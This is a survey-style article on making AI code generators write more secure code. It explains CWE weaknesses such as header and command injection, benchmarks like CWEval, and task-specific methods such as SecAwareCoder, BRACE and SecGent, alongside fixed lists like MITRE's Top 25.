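# Fitting security checks to the programming task in AI code generation

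## Code models, security weaknesses and the task-specific approach

A code model is a language model used to write or change programs. Its programs often do what the user wanted but still have security flaws, because nobody specified what the program should refuse to do. One group of methods addresses this by predicting which kinds of flaw a particular programming task is likely to introduce, then using that prediction to instruct or train the code model, or to test or repair its output.

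### A function that stores a header

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) uses a small web task that shows the difficulty. The code model has to write a JavaScript function that stores a user's value in an HTTP response header. Headers are lines of text that a web server sends before a page, for example to set a cookie. Each line ends with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed. If the user's value contains those characters, the browser reads whatever follows them as a new header, which lets the user write part of the server's response.

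The catalogue entry for this flaw, MITRE's *CWE-113*, includes an example attack on a blog that copies an author's name into a cookie. A name like "Jane Smith" is harmless, but an attacker can submit "Wiley Hacker" followed by a line break and the first line of a new HTTP response. The server's reply then splits into two responses, and the attacker controls everything in the second, which can carry a malicious script or put a false page in a shared cache.

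Al Mamun and Uddin gave the task description five times to Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight code model from Alibaba, with no advice about security. The description doesn't mention line breaks, and all five programs stored the value without checking it. The programs worked on ordinary values, but an attacker could have broken all of them.

The researchers next used the task description as a query to retrieve the five closest entries from a public catalogue of security flaws, and put them in the prompt along with a general instruction to write secure code. This time the model checked for line breaks, but it also added a pattern that accepts only a single language tag, such as `en-US`, in the language header. Browsers routinely send a list there, and the function rejected even `en-US, en;q=0.9`, which the task description gives as a valid value. Four of the five programs blocked the attack but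 were unusable for this reason.

Qwen's error is easy to make in good faith. MITRE advises programmers to "accept known good" input and to reject or transform the rest, and a programmer who followed that advice with too short a list of good values would write much the same code. The experiment provides no evidence that the advice led to Qwen's error.

SecGent, the system Al Mamun and Uddin built, led the same model to a narrower check that refuses any value containing a carriage return or a line feed and stores everything else. Four of its five programs resisted the attack and handled the valid values. SecGent can also be too strict. In two other cases, its automatic repairs mistakenly treated sound programs as having this kind of flaw and made them refuse any header value containing a space, including the ordinary `gzip, deflate`.

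The damage an unchecked header can do depends on the software around the function. SonarSource's *RSPEC 5167*, a rule page from a maker of code-checking tools, notes that modern web frameworks usually block this kind of attack by default. But the blog post *CRLF Injection in CPython's http.server and wsgiref* (aydinnyunus, 2026) traces the same hole to Python's built-in web server, which copied header values into its output without checking them. Python's maintainers responded with warnings in the documentation.

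Better models still make this mistake. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, the newest from August 2026, and found the flaw in nearly all the working programs from every model family except OpenAI's. The programs checked the type of header carefully but then assigned its value without removing the line breaks. OpenAI's GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs, but its successor lost part of that gain.

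### Weaknesses and the CWE catalogue

The "113" is a number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. A weakness is a type of mistake, which MITRE's *New to CWE* defines as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is the mistake in a particular product, and once it becomes public it receives a number in a different register, the CVE list, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. For example, response splitting is a weakness, and the flaw that once let attackers split the shopping cart's responses through a web address was a vulnerability.

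Each entry names and describes a mistake, explains its usual consequences, lists the languages and platforms where it tends to occur, shows faulty code and suggests ways to prevent it. This makes the catalogue useful for advising a code model, since one correct entry number leads to a page of ready-made guidance.

The hard part is finding the right CWE number for a task. Al Mamun and Uddin drew on 944 entries, most of them irrelevant to any given task. The entries overlap, and they range from abstract to specific. CWE-113, for example, is a special case of CWE-93, which covers all line-break injection, and one of MITRE's groupings also places CWE-113 under CWE-20, the failure to validate input. A single mistake can fit several entries. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) gives a few lines of C that read the length of a shopping list from the user and then reserve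 memory for that many items. Because the program never checks the length, it matches five entries, including excessive memory allocation and integer wraparound. A predicted entry can therefore differ from a task's official label and still identify the right danger.

### Trust boundaries and sinks

To predict a weakness, a method has to find the program's attack surface, which is all the places where an attacker can supply input or influence what happens. In *Toward Secure Code Generation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for two parts of this surface, trust boundaries and sinks. A trust boundary is the point where data from an untrusted source enters the program's own logic. A sink is an operation that does harm if untrusted data reaches it unchecked, such as a database query or an operating system command.

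In the header task, the trust boundary is the value that the function receives, and the sink is the header it writes. A check for line breaks is useful only when both are present. A function that only counted the characters in the same value would receive the same untrusted data but have no sink, so it would not need the check.

One of Wang and colleagues' own tasks has a more dangerous sink, the operating system's shell. The program must list the files in a directory that the user names. An insecure version inserts the name into a command string and passes it to the shell, which treats whatever follows a semicolon as a new command. A user who enters a directory name followed by `; rm MyImportantFile.txt` gets the listing and deletes the file. This weakness is called command injection (CWE-78). The secure version passes the directory name as a separate argument, so no shell interprets it.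 Both versions behave identically on ordinary directory names, so a developer who tries the program a few times and sees it work learns almost nothing about its security.

A static analyser can search for such paths automatically. It applies rules to source code without running it, for example by tracing data from where it enters the program to a dangerous operation. The rules miss some insecure programs and flag some safe ones, so the newer studies mostly run the code instead.

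### Functional tests, security tests and joint success

The header task comes from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each task has two kinds of test. A functional test runs the program on valid input and compares the result with the expected one. A security test runs it on attack input and checks for harm, which may show up as unsafe output, a long running time, an illegal memory access or altered data. A pass is evidence only about the inputs tested.

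Neither kind is enough alone. A program that does nothing at all will pass many security tests, as Peng and colleagues point out. Joint success, the measure that matters most in this field, is the share of programs that pass both. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, write the goal as a probability,

Pr[F = 1 and S = 1],

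where F is 1 if a program passes its functional tests and S is 1 if the same program passes its security tests. The words "the same program" carry the weight. If 80% of programs work and 80% are secure, joint success could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

Al Mamun and Uddin report results for Qwen3-Coder-30B over all 119 tasks. With the plain prompt, 76.5% of programs worked and 58.0% were secure. With the simple search, 65.4% worked and 69.1% were secure. Security rose by 11 points, but the share of working programs fell by the same amount. These separate scores can hide how many of the secure programs did not work. Subtracting the joint score, which counts programs that were both working and secure, from the security score gives that share.

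| Outcome, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Plain prompt | Simple search |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure (joint success) | 54.6% | 57.1% |
| Works but is insecure | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Is secure but does not work | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Fails both | 20.1% | 22.6% |

The added text removed well over half of the working but insecure programs. However, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by only 2.5 points, because the share of secure programs that didn't work more than tripled. The language-tag pattern in the header task is a small example of this.

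When a method tests its own code, it writes tests and uses them to guide repairs. These generated tests are separate from the benchmark's hidden tests, which the method cannot access. Only the hidden tests decide the score, because a program can pass a faulty generated test and still be wrong.

### Origins in threat modelling and the Copilot study

Engineers were asking how a design could go wrong long before code models existed. In threat modelling, a team takes the plan of a system, marks where outsiders can supply data, considers what an attacker would try at each point and chooses a defence. A misuse case is a short scenario describing something the system must prevent, such as resetting somebody else's password. It is the counterpart of a use case, which describes something a customer should be able to do, such as resetting their own. Threat modelling and misuse cases both take time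 and expertise, and engineers must repeat the work for each system. Wang and colleagues automate threat modelling in the opening phase of their method. They call this phase "task-adaptive threat modeling".

The case for applying this to code models dates from the summer of 2021, when GitHub released a preview of its Copilot assistant and Pearce and colleagues made the first systematic study of its security. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, which produced 1,689 usable programs. They checked these with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, where it could handle them and by hand where it couldn't, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

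Wang and colleagues cite the figure as the rate at which Copilot writes insecure code, but the experiment does not support so general a claim. Pearce and colleagues built their scenarios so that a naive answer could contain a weakness, and many everyday programming tasks carry no such risk. However, they looked only for the weakness each scenario targeted and counted only definite cases, which lowered the count. They did not test whether the programs worked.

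The variation between scenarios is more informative than the average. Copilot wrote 21 C programs to list a directory named by the user, and all of them were open to command injection. It also wrote 18 Python functions to redirect visitors only within one website, and none had the flaw that scenario tested for. A warning about shell commands would have been useful for the directory task but irrelevant to the redirect.

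Two years later, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python part with a newer Copilot in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*. According to the abstract, the vulnerable share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Some scenarios got worse, however. For one web function that reads outside data, the number of vulnerable programs rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22. Models have continued to improve, but they still write insecure code. When the prompt gave no security instruction, between 13% and 28% of all programs from the newest flagship models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested worked but failed the security tests.

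### What a prediction is for

The simplest remedy is a generic security prompt, which tells the model to write secure code without naming any weakness. It often helps, but the model still has to identify which risks matter, and Xu and colleagues think this causes much of the problem. Code models' training data includes security advisories and vulnerability databases. Xu and colleagues argue that the models can often write the right defence once someone names the danger, and call the unused knowledge dormant.

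In a task-specific method, a selector, which may be a language model or a search procedure, reads the task and names the weaknesses that seem relevant. Its most detailed output is what Wang and colleagues call a vulnerability hypothesis, which consists of a weakness, the step of the program where it could arise, and a proposed defence. For the header task, the hypothesis might be that a line break could start a new header at the step that stores the value (CWE-113), so the function should reject values that contain one.

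That sentence can go into the code model's instructions as task-specific guidance. It can also become a test that calls the function with a line break in the value and checks that the headers are unchanged. If the test fails, the code model can use the failure message to see what to repair. A developer who can train the model may also use the prediction during training, to choose examples or tests that match the weaknesses each task is likely to produce. A wrong prediction can affect the instructions, tests and training too, and may make the code reject a valid language list.

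Three systems from 2026 recur throughout the research on this approach. SecAwareCoder, by Wang and colleagues, plans a solution step by step, attaches hypotheses to the steps, and uses them to write the code, the tests and the repairs. BRACE, by Xu and colleagues, asks a language model to name the likely CWE entries, adds their descriptions and remedies to the code model's prompt, and runs no tests of its own. SecGent, by Al Mamun and Uddin, retrieves five CWE entries for each task and uses them to guide both the code and the tests. It accepts a repair only if the new code passes at least one generated test that the old code failed and still passes every test that the old code passed. None of the three retrains the code model, so all of them can work with commercial models available only through an online service.

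## What a fixed list of weaknesses misses

A selector adds work to every request. A team could avoid that work by using the same list of weaknesses for every task, for example by giving the code model MITRE's annual Top 25. It could also run a static analyser with one set of rules over all the model's code, or include the same security checklist in every request. None of these methods takes the task into account, which saves work but also causes them to miss risks.

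### How MITRE chooses the Top 25

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) begins with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into a web page that other people open. SQL injection, in which user input becomes part of a database command, is second. Command injection, the flaw in the directory-listing task, is ninth.

To draw up the list, MITRE took 39,080 vulnerabilities that had entered the public CVE register between June 2024 and June 2025 and counted which weaknesses had caused them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the score of a weakness X as

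Score(X) = Fr(X) × Sv(X) × 100,

where Fr(X) is how often X was the cause and Sv(X) is the average severity of the vulnerabilities it led to. MITRE rescales both so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A weakness halfway up the frequency scale with a severity of 0.8 would score 40. The rarest weakness scores zero, however much harm it does.

MITRE does this deliberately, reasoning that a mistake developers aren't making doesn't belong on the list. The cut-off at 25 is mostly for convenience. MITRE ranked 571 weaknesses, and its *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) advises readers to consider the next 15 as well.

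A ranking like this makes sense for a company deciding where to spend its security budget. But the score leaves out two facts needed to advise a code model about a single function, which are whether that function can have the flaw and whether the model is likely to introduce it.

### Relevance changes with language and task

The programming language alone rules out much of the list. Seven of the 2025 entries are mistakes in handling memory, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it. C programmers have to guard against these themselves. Python manages memory automatically, so ordinary Python functions rarely contain these mistakes.

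Wang and colleagues adapted a fixed list of weaknesses when they built CodeSecEval, a set of 255 Python tasks. For one part of the set, they started from the 2023 Top 25 and dropped eight entries as uncommon in Python, including the use of a null pointer. They also merged four overlapping entries on authentication and authorisation, which left 14 types.

A separate list for each language would solve this part of the problem, and MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* includes lists for C, C++, Java and PHP. But Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, counted 82 entries for C and 86 for C++, and a single function is unlikely to need more than a few.

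The task matters at least as much as the language. CWEval, the benchmark that includes the header task, covers 31 weakness types. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared several such benchmarks with the 2025 Top 25 and found only 10 of the 25 entries in CWEval. A Top 25 checklist would therefore omit about 21 of CWEval's 31 types, and 15 of its entries would match no task in the benchmark. One of the omitted types is CWE-113, the line-break flaw in the header task.

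Another weakness is log injection (CWE-117), which works in much the same way and has no entry in the Top 25. Al Mamun and Uddin describe a function that formats a message for a log. If the message contains a line break, the text after it can look like a separate log entry, so an attacker can fake entries. The code model's first version handled ordinary messages correctly but let line breaks and tabs through. After that version failed a security test, the model changed the code to replace them with spaces.

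The figure of 21 is based on exact matches only. But CWE entries overlap, and a list may include a broad parent entry without its narrower children. CWE-80, a basic form of cross-site scripting, isn't in the Top 25, but its parent, CWE-79, ranks first. Listing the parent is probably enough, because the defence against both is to convert the user's text so that the browser displays it instead of running it.

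For CWE-113, too, the list includes a broader parent entry, improper input validation (CWE-20), in 18th place, but this parent is much less helpful. A model given only the general instruction to validate its input could easily write the pattern that rejected browsers' language lists.

MITRE's own ranking also depends on how parent and child entries are counted. Before 2025, MITRE folded many narrow entries into broader ones before counting. When it stopped, improper privilege management (CWE-269) dropped off the list. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), that entry had 219 records of its own and would have had 633 with its children, which would probably have kept it on the list. SecurityWeek reported that hard-coded credentials, such as passwords written into the source code, dropped off in the same year. A team that copied each year's list into its prompt would have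 stopped warning about both weaknesses, in the case of privilege management mainly because MITRE changed how it counted.

CWEval is not a sample of everyday programming, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often a Top 25 checklist would fail on a team's own work. Other test sets cover even more weaknesses outside the list. *CWE-bench* (2026), for example, includes well over 100 weakness types, from mishandled certificates to risky default settings.

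### Models fail at some weaknesses far more than others

A warning that fits the task does little good if the model would have written safe code without it. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much the need for a warning varies. Veracode sells security-testing tools and has an interest in showing that AI-written code needs them, but the report describes its method in some detail.

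The test consists of 80 functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, each with part of the code missing. A comment describes what the missing code should do without mentioning security. Each function can be completed in a way that introduces one of four weaknesses, and Veracode's own analyser checks whether the completed code has it. The average pass rates across models bear little relation to the weaknesses' rankings in the Top 25.

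| Weakness | Average pass rate | Place in the 2025 Top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or broken encryption method (CWE-327) | 87% | Not listed |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% | 2nd |
| Basic cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% | Parent entry is 1st |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% | Not listed |

A model with MITRE's Top 25 in its prompt would be warned about SQL injection, which it usually avoids, but not about log injection, which it usually fails to prevent. MITRE's order is still defensible, because SQL injection can expose an entire database, while a forged log entry mostly misleads whoever reads the log. Even a small rate of SQL injection therefore justifies a warning. But for a function that only writes to a log, the relevant warning is the one about log injection, which the list omits.

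Veracode has a plausible explanation for the pattern. The safe way to query a database is to send the user's value separately from the command. This is safe wherever the value came from, so a model can learn to do it every time. But preventing log injection or cross-site scripting requires identifying which values an outsider controls, and a single function often doesn't contain that information.

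The company also calls this an architectural limitation that more training data won't fix. Its experiment can't establish that, because the models were given one function at a time and lacked information that a coding assistant could find elsewhere in the project. They could also have cleaned every value before logging it, whatever its source, much as the model in Al Mamun and Uddin's example did after a test failed.

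The exact rates also deserve some caution, because Veracode didn't test whether the programs worked and its analyser doesn't distinguish between the different paths a program can take. It might therefore flag a function that rejects messages with line breaks and logs only the rest.

The unevenness itself is well supported. The 2021 Copilot study found a similar contrast between its directory-listing and redirect tasks.

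A team could respond by building its own fixed list from the mistakes its model makes. The list would include log injection but would need regular revision, because the mistakes models make can change over time. Veracode's pass rates for SQL injection, for example, rose until about late 2024 and then levelled off. A list made for one company's model may also not suit another's, since OpenAI's models made the header mistake less often than the rest.

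### Analysers find different flaws in the same code

A static analyser has an advantage over a prompt here because it can apply hundreds of rules without interfering with the model's code generation. But the findings depend heavily on which analyser a team chooses.

Shahid and colleagues asked ten models to write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts, each based on one or more CWE entries, and ran three analysers on the results. GitHub's CodeQL reported 37 different CWE entries, Snyk Code 10, and Meta's CodeShield 3. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, but that matters less for a comparison of analysers.

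Much of the gap comes from what each tool checks for. Snyk Code had rules for 31 CWE entries in these languages and CodeShield had 23 rules, while CodeQL covered far more. Some of the gap seems to come from labeling. CodeQL's counts for four entries about file paths (CWE-22, 23, 36 and 73) are identical for every model, which suggests that it filed each finding under all four. GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* shows the same practice in another language, listing one log-injection rule under both CWE-116 and CWE-117. The 37 entries therefore probably represent fewer than 37 kinds of mistake. Some of the findings may also be false alarms.

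An analyser can also miss flaws for which it has a rule. For example, a program that should accept links to only one website might just test whether the address ends in `example.com`, which would also let through `evil-example.com`. An analyser can recognise this mistake by the form of the test, but programmers can write the same faulty test in many forms. Peng and colleagues, who built CWEval, give an example in which slight changes to the code defeat a URL-checking rule.

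Rules fitted to the tasks can be more dependable, though using them is already a step away from one rule set for everything. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them specific to the test scenarios, and the results matched manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs.

### Standing instructions in the prompt

Many coding assistants read a file of standing instructions from the project folder at the start of each session, and a team can put its security rules in that file. The rules can be general, such as a reminder to write safe code, or specific, such as a ban on certain functions. Experiments with fixed prompts give some idea of how well such rules are likely to work.

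Shahid and colleagues tested a general security prompt. They ran all 84 prompts twice, first telling the models only that they were helpful assistants and then telling them, among other things, "You're really good at keeping things safe online." With the security prompt, the number of different entries reported fell from 37 to 29 for CodeQL and from 3 to 2 for CodeShield, but rose from 10 to 12 for Snyk Code.

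Even the fall in CodeQL's count may overstate the benefit. Llama 2 produced code for 83 of the 84 prompts with the plain instruction but only 62 with the security instruction, so CodeQL had fewer programs to check. The number of different entries is also a poor measure of safety because it is the same whether a flaw appears once or fifty times.

Xu and colleagues measured joint success, which matters more. In a test with Python, JavaScript and Go programs, joint success was 33.8% with a plain prompt, 37.3% with a generic security prompt, and 42.2% when BRACE chose weaknesses for each task and named them. The share of programs that worked fell slightly, from 65.9% to 64.6% to 62.0%. The generic prompt was therefore worth having, but it raised joint success less than half as much as choosing weaknesses for each task did.

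Better wording might close some of that gap. Al Mamun and Uddin tested three automatic methods that tune a prompt on example tasks by rewriting its instructions, adding worked examples, or both. They tuned each prompt on 71 tasks and then used it unchanged on 48 others. Each new task still came with its own retrieved weaknesses, so the experiment tested fixed instructions and examples rather than a fixed list of weaknesses.

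One of the new tasks was to list a directory in Python, and its description gives `/tmp/reports` as a valid input. Using one method's prompt, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B wrote five programs that all resisted command injection, but only one of them worked. One program rejected all absolute paths, including `/tmp/reports`, and others allowed only directories inside the current one. Both restrictions are sensible for some programs, which makes them tempting as general rules, but this task called for neither.

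All five programs SecGent wrote for the same task worked and were secure. Across the 48 tasks and four models, its average joint success was 73.1%, compared with 61.0% for the best tuned prompt for each model. The comparison somewhat favors SecGent because it also tests and repairs its code.

None of these prompts closely resembles a working software team's rule file, which can name the company's approved encryption library or the function that every database query must go through. That information is useful because it stays the same from task to task, and no selector could find it in a public catalogue.

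### The case for a fixed list

The most obvious argument for a fixed list is that it requires fewer model calls. A checklist adds some text to the prompt, and an analyser runs without a language model. For each task, SecGent uses a model to write a search query, then makes three more calls to rank the results. It can then make up to 17 calls to produce five programs with their tests and repairs, where plain prompting takes five calls. The extra calls may well be justified for a bank's payment system, but probably not for a script that renames photos.

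Fixed lists are also easier to audit. A security officer can read the list once and know what went into every request. If a flaw gets through, the team can check whether the list covered it and add it if not. A selector produces a different list for each task, so anyone investigating a flaw has to work out what the selector chose for that task and why.

If a selector misses command injection, the instructions and the generated tests will probably both leave it out. An analyser whose fixed list includes command injection will still check for it, because its checks don't depend on the selector's prediction.

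Though short, the Top 25 also clearly covers a large part of what goes wrong in real software. Its 25 weaknesses appear 28,336 times in MITRE's 39,080 records, though some records include more than one, so the ratio is not the exact share of vulnerabilities covered. The list is still relevant to newer models. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark around real vulnerabilities that covers 21 of the 25 entries, and the best of six coding agents wrote working and secure code for only about a quarter of the tasks.

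These arguments support keeping a fixed list as a minimum and adding task-specific checks, because the two tend to miss different weaknesses. The list misses log injection every time, while a selector might catch it in a logging task but overlook something common in the next one. An analyser's rule about memory usually does no harm when the program has no such flaw, whereas irrelevant warnings in a prompt can make the code worse. It therefore makes sense to keep the long list in the analyser and reserve the prompt for a few severe weaknesses, the project's own rules and whatever the selector finds in the task. Some gaps will remain, because neither a public list nor a selector will cover a policy that nobody has written down, such as which employees may see which records.

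## Working out which weaknesses a task invites

Programming requests often share few words with CWE entries, because a request describes what a program should do and an entry describes how a program goes wrong. A request to list the files in a directory, for example, needn't mention shells or semicolons. A selector has to match requests to entries despite this difference, usually before any code exists. SecAwareCoder reasons from a plan of the program, BRACE prompts a language model for CWE numbers, and SecGent searches the catalogue.

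### Deriving weaknesses from a plan

SecAwareCoder starts with a language model in a role that Wang and colleagues call the Analyzer. The Analyzer first writes a blueprint, a list of the program's steps without any code. It then follows the data through those steps and marks the trust boundaries and sinks. It also marks attacker-controlled flows, meaning the variables an attacker can manipulate to change which path the program takes, how much time or memory it uses, or what a sensitive operation receives. Finally, it writes vulnerability hypotheses, each linking a CWE entry to one step and one defence.

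The directory-listing task in their benchmark asks for a Python function, `find_files(directory)`, that takes a directory path and returns a list of the file names in it. The function should raise "an appropriate exception" if it can't. A blueprint for this task might look like this:

1. Receive the path from the caller.
2. Check that it leads to a directory.
3. Get the names of the files in that directory.
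4. Return the names as a list.

The trust boundary is at step 1, assuming that an outsider can choose the path. The path then flows through step 2 into step 3. Whether step 3 is a sink depends on code that hasn't been written yet. The path becomes part of a command if the program runs `ls` through the shell, but command injection is impossible if it calls Python's `os.listdir`, which doesn't use a shell. The hypothesis therefore has to be conditional: if step 3 runs an external command, a user could add a second command to the path (CWE-78), so the program should pass the path as a separate argument or use a library function.

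The main advantage of this procedure is that it shows where the danger is as well as naming it. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the task is to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and the Analyzer chose improper input validation (CWE-20). That same broad entry would have helped little in the header task, but here it came with an instruction to accept only a fixed set of characters. The code model then wrote its own parser instead of using Python's `eval`, which would have run any code hidden in the expression.

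The procedure needs no search index or collection of examples. It can also start from existing code, in which case the Analyzer looks for the flaw in the insecure program.

Wang and colleagues didn't score the Analyzer's hypotheses, so it's harder to say how often they are right. They found that finished programs were somewhat worse without this phase, but a program can improve even when the hypothesis names the wrong entry.

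### Policy that the task leaves open

Every defence implies a decision about what the program should refuse. The directory task leaves several of those decisions open because it doesn't specify who supplies the path or which directories that person may see.

An Analyzer could reasonably add a second hypothesis at step 2, for path traversal (CWE-22), in which a path such as `../../etc` leads out of the intended folder. The usual defence is to confine the function to one base folder, but the task names no base folder, and Wang and colleagues' secure solution accepts any directory that exists. Confinement would suit a public website but not an administrator's backup script. A selector that reads only the task can't distinguish these cases and may add confinement as a guess. The programs that refused `/tmp/reports` in the CWEval version of this task were based on the same guess.

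The benchmark's tests require some smaller details that a reader couldn't predict from the task. An empty path must raise a `ValueError`, and a path of `None` must raise a `TypeError`. The shortest solution, `return os.listdir(directory)`, is immune to command injection but would fail both tests, because Python raises a `FileNotFoundError` for an empty path and lists the current directory for `None`.

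These requirements come from a rule that Wang and colleagues call explicit rejection. For invalid or hostile input, the program must stop with one of a set of accepted exceptions. This makes the result easy to check and keeps a program from passing because it crashed for an unrelated reason. It also means that a program can fail for raising the wrong type of exception, even when the selector correctly identified command injection.

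Another problem with using the task to test selectors is that its example path, `Test/CWE-78_01/dir1`, contains the number of the weakness. The benchmark's review checklist rules out descriptions that disclose the weakness, but this one seems to have been missed. A model that has learned the catalogue could pick the right entry from the folder name without reasoning about shells.

### Asking a model for CWE numbers

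BRACE omits the plan. Its selector is a language model prompted to predict weaknesses that could plausibly arise while someone implements the task. The selector receives the task and a maximum number of predictions, K, but not the benchmark's label, a reference solution or any generated code. For each prediction, it returns a CWE number, a name, a relevance score and a short reason.

Xu and colleagues then clean up the answer with ordinary program code:

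R = Take_K(Dedup([p in Parse(z), where id(p) is in C])).

Here z is the selector's raw answer and C is the set of numbers in a local copy of the catalogue. Read from the inside out, the formula turns the answer into a list of predictions, drops any whose number isn't in the catalogue, removes repeats and keeps the first K of what remains.

Suppose K is 3 and the selector returns CWE-78, CWE-9999 and CWE-22 for the directory task. CWE-9999 doesn't exist, so BRACE drops it without replacing it and continues with the other two. If none of the numbers are valid, the code model gets the original task with no security advice. BRACE keeps the predictions in the selector's order and doesn't use the relevance scores, which are only for later auditing.

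Next, BRACE discards the selector's wording, looks up each remaining number, and gives the code model the official name, description and mitigations. It does this because language models can give the right number and still describe the weakness badly.

One drawback is that the selector's short reason, which may be the only part of its answer that refers to this particular task, never reaches the code model. The code model receives a general account of command injection and must infer that the danger lies in the step that reads the directory. The check also catches only numbers that don't exist. If the selector names a real weakness that has nothing to do with the task, BRACE still passes it on with an official description.

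This approach is appealing because it is simple. It takes one model call per task and no search index, and a team can store the result and reuse it for every code model and attempt. Its main limitation is the selector's accuracy. Xu and colleagues checked how often six models named the exact CWE entry that CWEval assigns to each of its 119 tasks.

| Selector | Correct on first prediction | Correct within two | Correct within three |
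|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.6% | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.6% | 30.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 32.8% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.4% | 53.8% | 58.0% |

The smallest model did badly partly because 35 of its answers were unreadable, but even among the 84 readable ones, only 11 had the right entry. Larger models generally did better, although Qwen3 8B beat Qwen3 14B when both had three predictions.

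Gemma 4 31B, the selector BRACE uses, found the exact entry for 69 tasks. For 15 of those, the match was its second or third prediction, which is a good reason to pass on more than one. For 13 of the 50 tasks it missed, one of its predictions was a direct parent or child of the right entry. Counting those as correct raises its score from 58% to 69%.

All six selectors are open-weight models that a team can run on its own hardware. Larger commercial models might choose better, but Xu and colleagues didn't include any in this comparison.

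### Searching a rewritten catalogue

A search of the catalogue can't return a number that doesn't exist, and it can find obscure entries that a model would rarely name. But searching with the task description alone works poorly because the description and the catalogue are worded differently. SecGent therefore changes both the catalogue and the query.

Al Mamun and Uddin had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, rewrite all 944 records once, in advance. For each weakness, the model used MITRE's name and description to write one sentence and a few keywords in the words a developer would use, covering the input, the operation and the consequence. MITRE's description of log injection (CWE-117) is about a product that "constructs a log message from external input" without neutralising it. The new version begins "user-supplied data is written directly to log", with keywords such as "format"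 and "write". The model was given no benchmark tasks, so the rewriting wasn't tailored to the test.

For each task, the same model describes a hypothetical insecure way to carry it out and explains why it would be insecure, without naming a CWE entry. SecGent adds this text to the task description and searches with both. This technique, called hypothetical document embeddings, is based on the idea that an invented answer resembles the documents in a collection more closely than a question does.

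The whole selection takes three steps:

q = h(l, s)

U = Top_20 sim(s + q, C)

K = Top_5 r(l, s, q, U).

In the first line, the query writer h takes the programming language l and the task description s and produces the imagined insecure solution q. In the second, an embedding model turns the combined text s + q and every record in the catalogue C into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The search keeps the 20 records whose numbers are most similar to the query's. In the third, a reranker r, which is again the language model, reads those 20 records alongside the task and gives each a relevance score from 0 to 100. It does this three times with the records in different orders, because a record's position in a list can affect its score. SecGent averages the results and keeps the top five. (K here is the set of chosen records, whereas in BRACE it is a number.)

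The imagined solution doesn't have to be right. For one log-injection task in C, the query writer came up with a program that used `sprintf`, a function that can write past the end of a buffer. CWEval's security test for that task is about line breaks in log messages, not buffer overflows. But the text also described putting a user's message into a log, and log injection was still among the final five weaknesses.

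Al Mamun and Uddin measured recall, the share of the 119 tasks for which the search found the benchmark's CWE entry or a direct child of it.

| Search method | Found in top five | Found in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Task description, MITRE's original text | 47.1% | 64.7% |
| The same, with reranking | 67.2% | 72.3% |
| Imagined solution, rewritten catalogue | 75.6% | 85.7% |
| The same, with reranking | 89.1% | 93.3% |

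The direct search ranked the right record in the top five for 56 tasks and sixth to tenth for another 21, behind less relevant records. A reranker is good at fixing this because it can assess whether a weakness applies to the task, whereas the search only measures how similar two texts are. Reranking raised the number of tasks with the right record in the top five from 56 to 80.

But a reranker can only reorder the records that the search returns. The rewritten catalogue and the imagined solution help the search find the right record. Together they put it in the top ten for 102 tasks, compared with 77 for the direct search, and in the top five for 90.

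Reranking then raised the top-five count to 106 tasks. The top-ten count had been only 102 before reranking, so the reranker must have moved at least four records up from the bottom half of the pool. Al Mamun and Uddin changed the catalogue and the query at the same time, so we can't tell from their figures which change helped more.

SecGent always returns five weaknesses, even for a function that only counts the letters in a word, whereas BRACE's selector may return fewer than its maximum.

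### Why 69% and 89% are not comparable

BRACE's best score and SecGent's come from the same 119 tasks, but they don't establish that searching works better than asking, because the tests differed in other ways. SecGent had five chances to find the right entry, compared with BRACE's three. Different language models chose the entries, and the two teams counted successes differently. Al Mamun and Uddin accept a direct child of the right entry but not a parent. Xu and colleagues accept neither in their 58% figure and both in their 69% figure.

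The result for one CWEval task, which exists in five languages, depends on the rule for matching predictions to labels. The task is labeled CWE-943, which covers injection into any kind of data query. Gemma 4 31B predicted SQL injection (CWE-89), a child of that entry, in all five languages. These predictions are five misses under Xu and colleagues' strict rule but would be five successes under Al Mamun and Uddin's rule, which would put BRACE's score between 62% and 69%.

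The remaining gap of 20 points or more could come from a better method, the two extra predictions or a better language model. A fair test would give both systems the same language model, number of predictions and rule.

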